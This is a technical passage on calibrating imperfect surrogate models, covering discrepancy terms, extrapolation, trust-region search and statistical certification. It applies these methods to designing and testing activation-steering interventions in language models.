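| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 observations between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true efficiency. The estimate also depends on the range the data come from, because a different line fits best in each range.

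Adding a vague δ, a mean-zero Gaussian process with no other information, fixes part of this. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations. The estimate of β becomes much less certain and no longer gets worse as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Under the prior, δ is equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas friction only reduces the output. A slope of 0.565 leaves a discrepancy of +0.05 at x = 1 and −0.09 at x = 4, which fits that prior better than the always-negative discrepancy left by the true slope.

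A vague δ helps little outside the range of the data. When the observations stop at x = 4, adding more of them doesn't improve the prediction at x = 6. O'Hagan reports that the prediction is still acceptable at x = 6 but gets worse further out, where it relies on the fitted simulator alone. The intervals are wide but may still not be wide enough.

### Why the data can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy

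For any β, we can define δ(x) as the real output minus βx, so that βx + δ(x) matches the real output exactly. Even unlimited observations would determine only this sum, so β is not identifiable. Carmassi, Barbillon and colleagues (2018) note in *Bayesian calibration of a numerical code for prediction* that statisticians raised this problem in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

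Only knowledge from elsewhere can separate the two parts. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tried a prior with four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

The real slope at zero is β + δ′(0), so the second condition makes β equal to that slope, which can be estimated from the data. The last two conditions require losses to grow with effort. Calibration with this prior recovered the true efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) objects that such precise conditions on derivatives are hard to obtain. Prior information about the discrepancy is also needed in Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching example with an imperfect simulator of a ball falling from a tower. A standard discrepancy term gives good predictions at times with data, but a reliable estimate of gravity requires a discrepancy term with more prior information.

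Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining the right θ as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average. This makes θ identifiable, but for the simple machine, the "right" efficiency then changes with the range of x (bottom row of the table).

*Physical Parameter Calibration* instead fixes the average of δ over a chosen range. With unlimited data, setting the average to zero between 0.2 and 4 would give an estimate of 0.574 for the machine's efficiency. Setting it to zero between 0.2 and 1, where friction matters less, would give 0.628. The method gives exactly 0.65 only if someone supplies the true average loss, which is again knowledge about δ.

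*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) extends this approach with a term for the curved part of the simulator's response to θ. In one simulation with 61 observations, the typical error in θ fell from 0.80 with the closest-fit definition to 0.01. The model was fitted to data with x between 0 and 1, and its predictions were also more accurate over the range from −1 to 2. The estimates of θ stayed accurate when Li and Xiong imposed a wrong average on δ, so something other than that average must have determined them. However, the true θ in each of these simulations is the midpoint of the range that the method searches, so the tests can't rule out that the method is biased towards the midpoint. Li and Xiong also report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making at temperatures far above those in their data, which is more direct evidence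 that extrapolation can work.

### Steering harder than anyone has measured

Suppose, purely for illustration, that steering at strength a has the effect

0.65a / (1 + a/20)

on some score. This is the simple machine again, with effort replaced by strength. The effect levels off as a grows and never exceeds 13. A designer measures it at strengths 1, 2 and 4 and fits a line through the origin. The least-squares slope is

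(1 × 0.619 + 2 × 1.182 + 4 × 2.167) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = 0.555

| Strength | Real effect | Predicted effect | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.11 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.22 | +0.05 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 8.9 | +3.1 |

The gap at strength 16 is more than 40 times the largest gap in the data. There is no sign of it in the first three rows, and with a little noise in the measurements the line would look like an excellent fit.

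We can add a Gaussian process for δ, with a correlation length of 2 and a standard deviation estimated from the same three points. At strength 3, this raises the prediction from 1.66 to 1.68, closer to the real 1.70. At strength 16, the estimate of δ has returned to zero, and the prediction is 8.7 with a 95% interval of about 8.2 to 9.2. The real effect is nearly 12 standard deviations below the prediction. The interval is too narrow because we estimated the standard deviation where δ was small. A different correlation length would give a different interval, but we can't determine the right length from three measurements close together.

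Steering has one advantage over the machine. At strength zero, the predicted and real effects are both zero, so δ(0) = 0 by definition. If the effect is a difference between logits, backpropagation through the real network also gives the exact slope at zero. A surrogate that uses this slope satisfies δ′(0) = 0, and the designer has the correct β, 0.65, without fitting anything.

With the right parameter, the line 0.65a predicts 10.4 at strength 16, which is further from the actual value of 5.8 than the earlier forecast was. The designer can now compute δ exactly at the three measured strengths, but must still guess how it continues beyond them. If δ keeps growing with the square of the strength, as it nearly does for small a, its value of −0.43 at strength 4 becomes −6.9 at strength 16, and the forecast drops to 3.5. Both forecasts satisfy the two conditions at zero.

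Knowing the general shape helps somewhat. If the effect never falls as strength increases, it must be at least 2.2 at strength 16. If each further unit of strength also adds no more than the one before, the effect can't exceed 8.1, the value on the straight line through the points at strengths 2 and 4. This rules out the fitted line's 8.9 but still allows anything from 2.2 to 8.1. If we knew the exact formula, two perfect measurements would be enough to recover both constants. But with the points at 2 and 4, an error of 0.05 in the second measurement would move the forecast from 5.8 to 6.5.

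A designer may not know even the general shape. Skifstad and colleagues saw with their PID controller that strong steering can make a network incoherent, so an effect may rise and then fall. The temperature in O'Hagan's second example also rises and then falls, because an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives the object's temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the real temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). When fitted without a discrepancy term to 91 observations between t = 0.1 and t = 1, the simulator predicts a peak of 19.4 at t = 5.0, but the real peak is 12.2 at t = 2.24.

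If t were a steering strength, a designer looking for the greatest effect would choose t = 5.0 and expect 19.4. The actual effect would be 7.6, well below what a much weaker intervention would have achieved.

### Placing the discrepancy inside the model

Even at familiar strengths, the discrepancy term corrects only the measured quantity. A δ fitted to how often a steered network mentions London can't correct predictions of how fluently the network writes. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) makes this objection for engineering, where engineers often have to make a decision before they can measure the quantity of interest. They could add a second discrepancy term for that quantity, but they would have no data to fit or test it.

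They instead put the discrepancy where the error arises. Many physical models combine a reliable law with a rougher formula for some part of the system. Oliver and colleagues use a mass on a spring with a damper:

mass × acceleration = −kx − cẋ

Here x is the position and ẋ is the velocity. The law of motion is reliable, but the damper's resistance may not be proportional to velocity, for example because the damper warms up as it moves. Oliver and colleagues therefore let c vary randomly and learn from the data how much it should vary. They have position data for masses of 1 and 2 and want to predict the highest speed of a mass of 5. The variation in c affects position and speed through the same equation, so what they learn from the positions also applies to the speed.

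In a neural network, the reliable part is unusually good, because its equations are known exactly. In a replacement model, only the MLPs are approximate, so the discrepancy belongs at each MLP's output:

MLP(x) = TC(x) + δ(x)

Suppose an error e in this layer's output changes a topic score by 2e and a fluency score by 5e. If the topic score is 0.2 higher than predicted, and this layer is the only source of error, then e is 0.1 and the fluency score should be off by 0.5. A discrepancy term added to the topic score couldn't predict the fluency error.

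The constants that Ameisen and colleagues add to their local replacement model are discrepancy terms of this kind. They stay fixed during an intervention, but Li's results on SAEs show that the real remainder changes. A useful δ would have to be a function of the layer's input, learned from perturbed runs.

### When does this allow extrapolation?

Oliver and colleagues consider extrapolation with an embedded discrepancy safe only if the reliable law holds in the new situation and the rougher formulas stay within the range where they were fitted and tested. The range for each formula can differ from the range of the whole problem. For example, an engineer can predict how a new building will respond to new loads because the formula for the material depends on local conditions such as strain and temperature, which the tests may already cover. If the strain anywhere in the computed solution exceeds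 what was tested, the tests no longer support the prediction.

For a network, the corresponding check would compare each approximated layer's inputs with the inputs in its calibration data. A prompt on a new topic might pass this check, while steering at strength 16 might fail it at several layers.

The existing data must also be plausible outcomes of the model with all its stated uncertainties. Oliver and colleagues suggest treating a measurement as implausible if it falls outside the most probable 95% or 99% of predicted outcomes. Passing this test isn't enough if the prediction depends strongly on something that hardly affects the measurements. To find such cases, they vary each parameter and each rough formula and see which outputs change. They recommend fitting the model to many simple experiments on single components and testing it with a few experiments on something close to the full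 system, because components can behave differently when they interact.

None of this protects against an unknown process. If the process affects the prediction but not the measurements, the method does not reveal that anything is missing. The hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted would go unnoticed this way if the calibration data came only from ordinary prompts.

### What should the discrepancy depend on?

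Whether a new case counts as extrapolation depends partly on the variables that describe it. Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, study a simulator that predicts the binding energy of atomic nuclei, the energy needed to take a nucleus apart. They had 75 nuclei for fitting and 885 for validation. The usual discrepancy term would be a function of the simulator's inputs, the numbers of protons and neutrons. Yuchi and colleagues argue that the 75 nuclei cover these numbers so unevenly that such a term would have to extrapolate, making the predictions less accurate.

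They instead use intermediate quantities that the simulator computes. From 26 candidates, they chose two parts of the energy from the electric repulsion between protons. The typical error on the validation nuclei was 1.82 MeV (million electronvolts) without a discrepancy term and 1.59 MeV with the new one.

The improvement depends on more than the choice of variables. When Yuchi and colleagues fitted the simulator's parameters first and added a discrepancy in the same two variables afterwards, the error was 1.80 MeV, barely better than with no discrepancy. They argue that a discrepancy in proton and neutron numbers would extrapolate badly, but they didn't test one. Their method keeps δ small, and they acknowledge that on the simple machine it would favour a slope that passes through the data over the true efficiency.

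For steering, a discrepancy could depend on the layer ℓ, the strength a, the direction v and the context c. The manual for mogp-emulator describes a discrepancy over three inputs of a spot-welding process, and the same form extends to four:

Cov(δ, δ′) = σ² exp(−θ₁(ℓ − ℓ′)² − θ₂(a − a′)² − θ₃‖v − v′‖² − θ₄‖c − c′‖²)

Here c would be a list of numbers describing the prompt, such as an average activation, and each θ sets how quickly the correlation fades as the corresponding number changes. This method is a proposal and is not yet established for networks. Zhang and colleagues' correction of attribution patching is related.

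The formula would probably need better variables. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every pair of random unit vectors is almost at right angles, so ‖v − v′‖² is close to 2 and measuring one direction would give about equally little information about all the others. Raw strength is also a poor choice, because a vector of length 10 is a large change to an activation of length 20 but a small one to an activation of length 200. The ratio of the two lengths, which Vitenko holds fixed when steering, may carry over better between prompts and layers. Like the intermediate quantities in the nuclear study, it describes what happens inside the model rather than the setting someone chose.

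Strength is the easiest of the four variables to handle, because a designer who wants to know the effect at strength 16 can usually run the network and measure it. Contexts are harder, because a deployed model will receive prompts that nobody has tried. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, most steering methods harmed fluency more in other languages than in English. A discrepancy term fitted to the English results would have contained no information about the additional loss.

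## Which checks should an intervention pass before it is relied on?

Statisticians need emulators because simulators such as Galform are slow. A language model answers a prompt in seconds, so a designer could apply each intervention to the real network, measure the effect, and ignore the surrogate's prediction.

An effect measured on the real network is better evidence than one the surrogate predicts for the same prompts. Designers should therefore use the surrogate only to find candidate interventions, and make the final choice by running those candidates on the real network. The surrogate still saves most of the work by narrowing thousands of candidates to a short list.

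Testing doesn't remove the need for prediction, because an intervention will also be used on prompts that nobody has written yet. Suppose a vector raises the share of answers mentioning London by 25 percentage points on 1,000 test prompts, and the designer expects the same effect in use. That expectation is also a model, f̂(u, c) = 25 for every context c, and is much cruder than a transcoder.

The surrogate is like an emulator on contexts the designer can run, because the designer can measure any disagreement with the real network and reduce it by adding runs. It is like an imperfect simulator on contexts that appear only after deployment, because more runs on the test prompts won't expose an error that occurs only elsewhere, and a discrepancy term fitted to those prompts has to be extrapolated.

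Neuroscientists already use models to choose interventions, then test them in experiments. *Closed-loop experiments and brain machine interfaces with multiphoton microscopy* (Hira, 2023) describes studies that search a model, or "digital twin", of an animal's visual cortex for images that should excite certain neurons, show those images to the animal, and repeat the loop. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used a model to choose where to stimulate the visual cortex of two macaques performing a recognition task. In one experiment, predicted and measured shifts in the monkeys' choices had correlations of 0.58 and 0.53, but the average shift wasn't significantly above zero. In another, with one monkey, the shift was significant but the correlation was only 0.09. The model tended to overestimate the effects, and there is still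 no comparison with randomly chosen sites. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of macaque neurons only on a digital twin. Images generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons in one area above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, but the twin supplied the responses, so the test can't reveal the twin's errors.

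### An order for the checks

Checks that take little time or compute should come early, so that they can catch a bug or a useless surrogate before anyone runs a large test. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and the designer should set them before measuring anything.

| Check | Pass if | Status for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply the intervention at size zero | Outputs match the unmodified network's | In use |
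| 2. Measure held-out interventions from the region the search will visit | Errors stay within a stated tolerance | Borrowed from emulator validation; researchers have mostly tested other regions |
| 3. Regress measured effects on predicted ones | Slope near 1, intercept near 0 | Correlations are common, slopes are rare |
| 4. Search in limited steps | Each accepted step delivers at least a quarter of its predicted gain | Borrowed from optimisation |
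| 5. Try other directions of equal size | The designed direction beats all of 19 random ones | In use, often with fewer directions |
| 6. Measure side effects | Each loss is below its limit | In use |
| 7. Check internal states | The effect doesn't depend on unusual activity in later layers | In use, but the detectors miss some cases |
| 8. Test on untouched contexts | The upper bound on the failure rate is below its limit | Tested on small models |

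### Checks before the search

A steering vector with α = 0, or a weight edit with ΔW = 0, should leave every logit unchanged. If it doesn't, the code probably has a bug. For example, it may replace the activation with its SAE reconstruction even when no coefficient has changed, and every later measurement would then include the damage from reconstruction. If the measured effect is a grade for generated text, the runs with and without the intervention need the same random seed, or sampling noise will look like a difference. Yu and colleagues' transcoder stays in the network permanently, so it would fail this check against the original network, and the designer would have to count that difference as a side effect.

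The second check should use interventions that the search visits rather than random ones, because a search moves towards places where the surrogate overestimates the effect. These interventions can be collected by running the search several times with other starting points or target features, and then measured in the real network. They must not be in the surrogate's training data. If the surrogate gives uncertainty intervals, about 95% of the measured effects should fall within its 95% intervals, and the Mahalanobis distance can catch correlated errors.

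Most surrogates of neural networks come without uncertainty estimates, so the designer has to set a tolerance. The 2ε bound means that a designer who can accept an intervention 0.2 worse than the best one needs a surrogate whose errors are at most 0.1. Finding no larger error in a sample doesn't prove that none exists.

The third check fits a line to the same measurements:

measured effect = intercept + slope × predicted effect

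Checks should compare the sizes of the predicted and measured effects as well as their correlation. If the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the measured effects are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is ten times too large. These predictions would still rank the interventions correctly, but they would be wrong as forecasts and misleading for choosing an intervention's strength.

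A slope below 1 can arise even when the surrogate is unbiased for each intervention, because independent errors in the predictions are enough to lower the expected slope to w, the shrinkage factor that corrects the optimiser's curse. The designer can use the fitted line to correct the predictions, but only in the region where the measurements lie. Fitting a separate line for each kind of context also helps, since slopes of 0.9 on English prompts and 0.3 on Chinese ones could average to a value that looks acceptable.

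*RealControlBench* (2026) separates a steering vector's direction from its dosage (strength), because estimating the direction and calibrating the strength fail in different ways. The regression can separate them too. Measuring many directions at one strength shows whether the surrogate picks good directions, and measuring one direction at many strengths shows whether it predicts the right strength.

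### Limiting each step of the search

Trust-region methods limit how far a search may go before it consults the real system again. Let u be the current intervention, s a proposed change to it, and Δ the longest change allowed. After trying the change in the real network, the designer computes

ρ = (f(u + s) − f(u)) / (f̂(u + s) − f̂(u))

which is the actual improvement divided by the predicted improvement. A value near 1 means that the surrogate predicted the step well. A value far below 1 means that it was too optimistic, and a negative value means that the step made things worse. The search repeats these steps:

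1. Fit a surrogate that agrees with the real network at u, in both value and slope.
2. Find the change s, no longer than Δ, with the largest predicted improvement.
3. Apply u + s to the real network and compute ρ.
4. If ρ is below 0.25, stay at u and halve Δ. If it is between 0.25 and 0.75, move to u + s and keep Δ. If it is higher and the step used the whole allowance, move and double Δ.
5. Refit the surrogate at the current point.

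Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, list thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, and halving and doubling the radius, as typical choices. They also cite a sensitivity analysis whose recommended thresholds were 0.0001 and 0.99, so other values can be reasonable. Some versions accept a step with a low positive ratio but still shrink the region.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A designer combines two perpendicular directions of length 1 into the steering vector av₁ + bv₂ and wants to raise the logit of one answer relative to another. Suppose the real effect is

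f(a, b) = 0.4a − 0.06a² + 0.3b − 0.005b²

The designer doesn't know this formula, but can measure f by running the network and get its slopes by backpropagation. The surrogate is a linear function with those slopes. The search starts without steering, and Δ is 10.

| Round | Start (a, b) | Slopes | Δ | Trial (a, b) | Predicted gain | Real gain | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
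| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.40, 0.30 | 10 | (8, 6) | 5.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | Reject, halve Δ |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0.40, 0.30 | 5 | (4, 3) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 | Accept, keep Δ |
| 3 | (4, 3) | −0.08, 0.27 | 5 | (2.6, 7.8) | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.83 | Accept, double Δ |

Without a limit on strength, optimising the linear surrogate would give an infinite strength. Round 1 shows that a strength of 10 is already too large for it. After round 2, the refitted slopes give a new direction, with slightly less v₁ and much more v₂, and the search reaches a total effect of 2.67. Sweeping the strength along the original direction would never have produced an effect above 1.55.

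Steering a real network may require such changes of direction. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a method that moves activations along a learned path instead of adding one fixed vector. These paths were curved and differed between tokens. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, the method was the first learned one to beat prompting consistently. It doesn't use trust regions, so these results support refitting only indirectly.

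### Making the surrogate agree with the network

A transcoder or an effect model won't usually have the right value and slope at u. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) reports that an additive or multiplicative correction can fix this for any cheap model. The additive version is

corrected f̂(u + s) = f̂(u + s) + [f(u) − f̂(u)] + [∇f(u) − ∇f̂(u)]·s

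where ∇ stands for the gradient. At s = 0, the corrected surrogate has exactly the real value and slope, so for small steps only errors in the curvature remain. This removes the slope errors that make a surrogate's gradient so unreliable in high dimensions.

The correction needs the real gradient, which isn't available if the effect is a grade for finished text. Trust-region methods without derivatives instead fit the surrogate to measured points near u, as *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026) describes. Rieussec and Bastin give the usual accuracy requirement, which is that for every step within Δ

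error in value ≤ κ₁Δ², error in slope at u ≤ κ₂Δ

for some constants κ₁ and κ₂. Halving Δ therefore cuts the permitted error in value to a quarter. Fitting a linear function takes one more measurement than there are dimensions, so it would take 2,305 for a steering vector in Gemma-2-2B but only 11 for a combination of ten chosen features. Restricting the search to a few features makes this affordable.

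Vector length is also a questionable measure of step size. *FishBack* (2026) finds that the effect of a small activation change on the network's output probabilities depends strongly on the direction of the change at every layer it examined. Two steps of length 5 can therefore alter those probabilities by very different amounts. A designer could limit the change in output probabilities instead. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual ball-shaped trust region with the region where a bound on the surrogate's error is small, which would suit surrogates that come with such a bound.

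Rieussec and Bastin prove that if the objective is smooth and the surrogate matches its value and slope, many rules for changing Δ bring the search to a point where the slope is zero. No small change improves the effect there, though a distant intervention might still be better. The proof also assumes exact measurements. If each measured gain has a standard error of 0.3, the ratio in round 3 has a standard error of about 0.2, and the designer can't tell whether to enlarge the region. Using the same prompts before and after each step reduces this noise.

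*An Additively Preconditioned Trust Region Strategy for Machine Learning* (2025) uses the ratio to train networks, but no published method seems to use it to choose steering vectors. Using it that way would protect only against surrogate errors on the prompts used in the search, so a vector could pass every round and still fail on other prompts.

### Is the direction responsible?

Adding any sufficiently large vector to a network's activations changes what it writes, so the designer should compare the chosen vector with others of the same length. Srivastav (2026) made this comparison in *Steering the Language Axis* when steering models between languages. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, the English-to-Chinese vector raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while a random vector of the same length gave 0.027. For steering from Chinese to English, the chosen vector reduced the share from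 0.890 to 0.001, while a random vector reduced it only to 0.866.

A designed direction that is no better than random would still rank first one time in 20 when compared with 19 random directions. But random directions are easy to beat. The vector that Shih and colleagues made for a task in Qwen beat a random one but did not beat every other vector they tried. A stricter control would use vectors built by the same recipe from shuffled labels or from an unrelated behaviour, which differ from the designed vector only in purpose.

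### Side effects and internal states

Srivastav also steered Qwen 3.5-2B towards Chinese while it answered 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| | No steering | Prompt asking for Chinese | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Chinese | 0.0 | 70.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Valid final answer | 100.0 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
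| Correct | 92.0 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 0.0 |

A surrogate that predicted only the language would rank strong steering first. Under moderate steering, 92.5% of the valid answers were correct, so much of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. A person reading the answers might not mind this, but a program that parses them would fail. With only 200 questions, the standard error at 92% accuracy is about two points, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed.

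The right baseline for side effects is the same network without steering on the same prompts, as in *RealControlBench*. Weaker steering nearly always does less damage, so methods should be compared at strengths where they express the target concept equally. *FishBack* raises the strength of each method until they match, then measures how much the rest of the output has changed.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for side effects when designing the intervention. It defines collateral damage as unintended change along other feature directions, and chooses the new activation that minimizes the expected square of that change. The weights in this objective come from the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, the same kind of statistic that ROME uses to protect stored facts. The method reduced performance on unrelated tasks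 less than standard steering did. However, its estimate of the damage is a prediction based on ordinary activations, so the designer still has to measure the model's behaviour.

For internal states, the range test of Liu and Chen is a better choice than distance from natural activations. Passing is weak evidence, since the test misses many in-range pathways. Failing is a good reason to test many more contexts, though it doesn't prove that the intervention will misbehave. Moving the intervention to an earlier layer is also worthwhile. In Srivastav's 20 full sweeps across layers, sufficiently strong steering always caused some kind of failure in the late layers, typically in the last quarter of the network.

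### Certifying the result

The last check is to test the intervention on contexts not used to fit the surrogate, choose the vector or set its strength. Srivastav found the language directions using United Nations documents and tested them on a separate translation dataset. But the sweeps over layers and strengths also used the translation dataset, so the best settings would need to be tested on fresh text.

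*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) supplies statistics for such tests. The evaluator first states which contexts and interventions the claim covers and how to score each test between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average score over those contexts and interventions. To measure a surrogate's fidelity, the evaluator can score a test 1 if the surrogate and the real network give the same answer under the same intervention, and 0 if they don't. For a finished steering vector, the intervention is fixed and only the contexts vary.

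A surrogate's fidelity should be reported with the range of interventions used to measure it, because fidelity can fall sharply as interventions get larger. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and made simplified versions by removing some of its units. The interventions replaced the activations of the remaining units with their values from another image. One version, which kept the 256 most variable of the 512 units in a layer, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

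If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with 95% confidence, the measured average is within

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 tests this is 0.043. The guarantee fails if the evaluator looks at the results along the way and stops when they look good. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any one look, but over ten equally spaced looks, the chance that it misses at least once is about 19%. With unlimited looks it eventually misses for certain. Someone who stops at a favourable moment is choosing the luckiest of several results, which is the optimiser's curse again.

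A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, so the evaluator can look after every test and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among all possible stopping points, giving the nth look a share of

0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

These shares add up to 0.05. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.095 instead of 0.043 because it allows for checking the results during testing.

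Asiaee's preferred method pays less by imagining a bet against each possible failure rate m. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, after each test, multiplies it by

1 + λ(B − m)

where B is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The bettor sets λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing the result. If m is the true failure rate, the bet is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject any m for which it does. Suppose every test succeeds and we want to reject m = 0.1. With λ = −½, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05, and it passes 20 after 62 successes.

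Asiaee's rule starts with smaller bets, so it needs 64 tests. A control with no units removed agreed with the original every time, and it took exactly 64 tests to certify 90% fidelity. Hoeffding's version needed 889. The method has also been practical on a language model, GPT-2 small. On one task, restoring three attention heads recovered about 96% of the model's preference for the right name, and 110 tests were enough to certify that at least 90% was recovered.

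An evaluator who suspects particular weaknesses may want to test those more often, and a surrogate could help identify them. Asiaee mixes such tests with ordinary ones and gives the oversampled cases less weight, so that the average still refers to the stated range. In the experiments, however, adaptive sampling didn't reduce the number of tests needed. The version that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 tests to show that one surrogate's fidelity was below 70%, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. To certify another surrogate at 90%, it took 3,800, compared with 1,217.

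Asiaee states that a certificate applies only to the chosen score and range. If the score measures agreement on outputs, a surrogate can be certified even if it produces the right outputs through the wrong mechanism.

### What 60 successes in 60 tests allow

Suppose a steering vector does what it should in all of 60 independent tests, and the evaluator had planned exactly 60. If it failed in 5% of contexts, it would still pass every test with probability

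0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

The result rules out failure rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence. A rate of 4.9% would mean 49,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 successes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The limit is higher if the evaluator had more freedom. If the evaluator checked after every test and could have stopped at any time, Asiaee's betting method gives a limit of slightly more than 10% after 60 successes. If the designer tested 20 vectors on the same 60 contexts and kept one with a perfect record, dividing the permitted 5% among the 20 gives a limit of 9.5%. If the vector fails and the designer adjusts it in response, the next final test needs new contexts because the old ones were used in the design.

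Sixty prompts made from six questions with ten paraphrases each may behave more like six independent tests than 60. If all ten paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together, then even with no failures in the 60 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%.

All of these limits assume that future contexts come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose every test prompt was in English, but 10% of prompts in use will be in other languages. The tests put no limit on failures in those languages, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

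0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.4%

Running more English prompts cannot bring this below 10%. The designer has to either test the other languages or switch the steering off when a prompt arrives in one of them.
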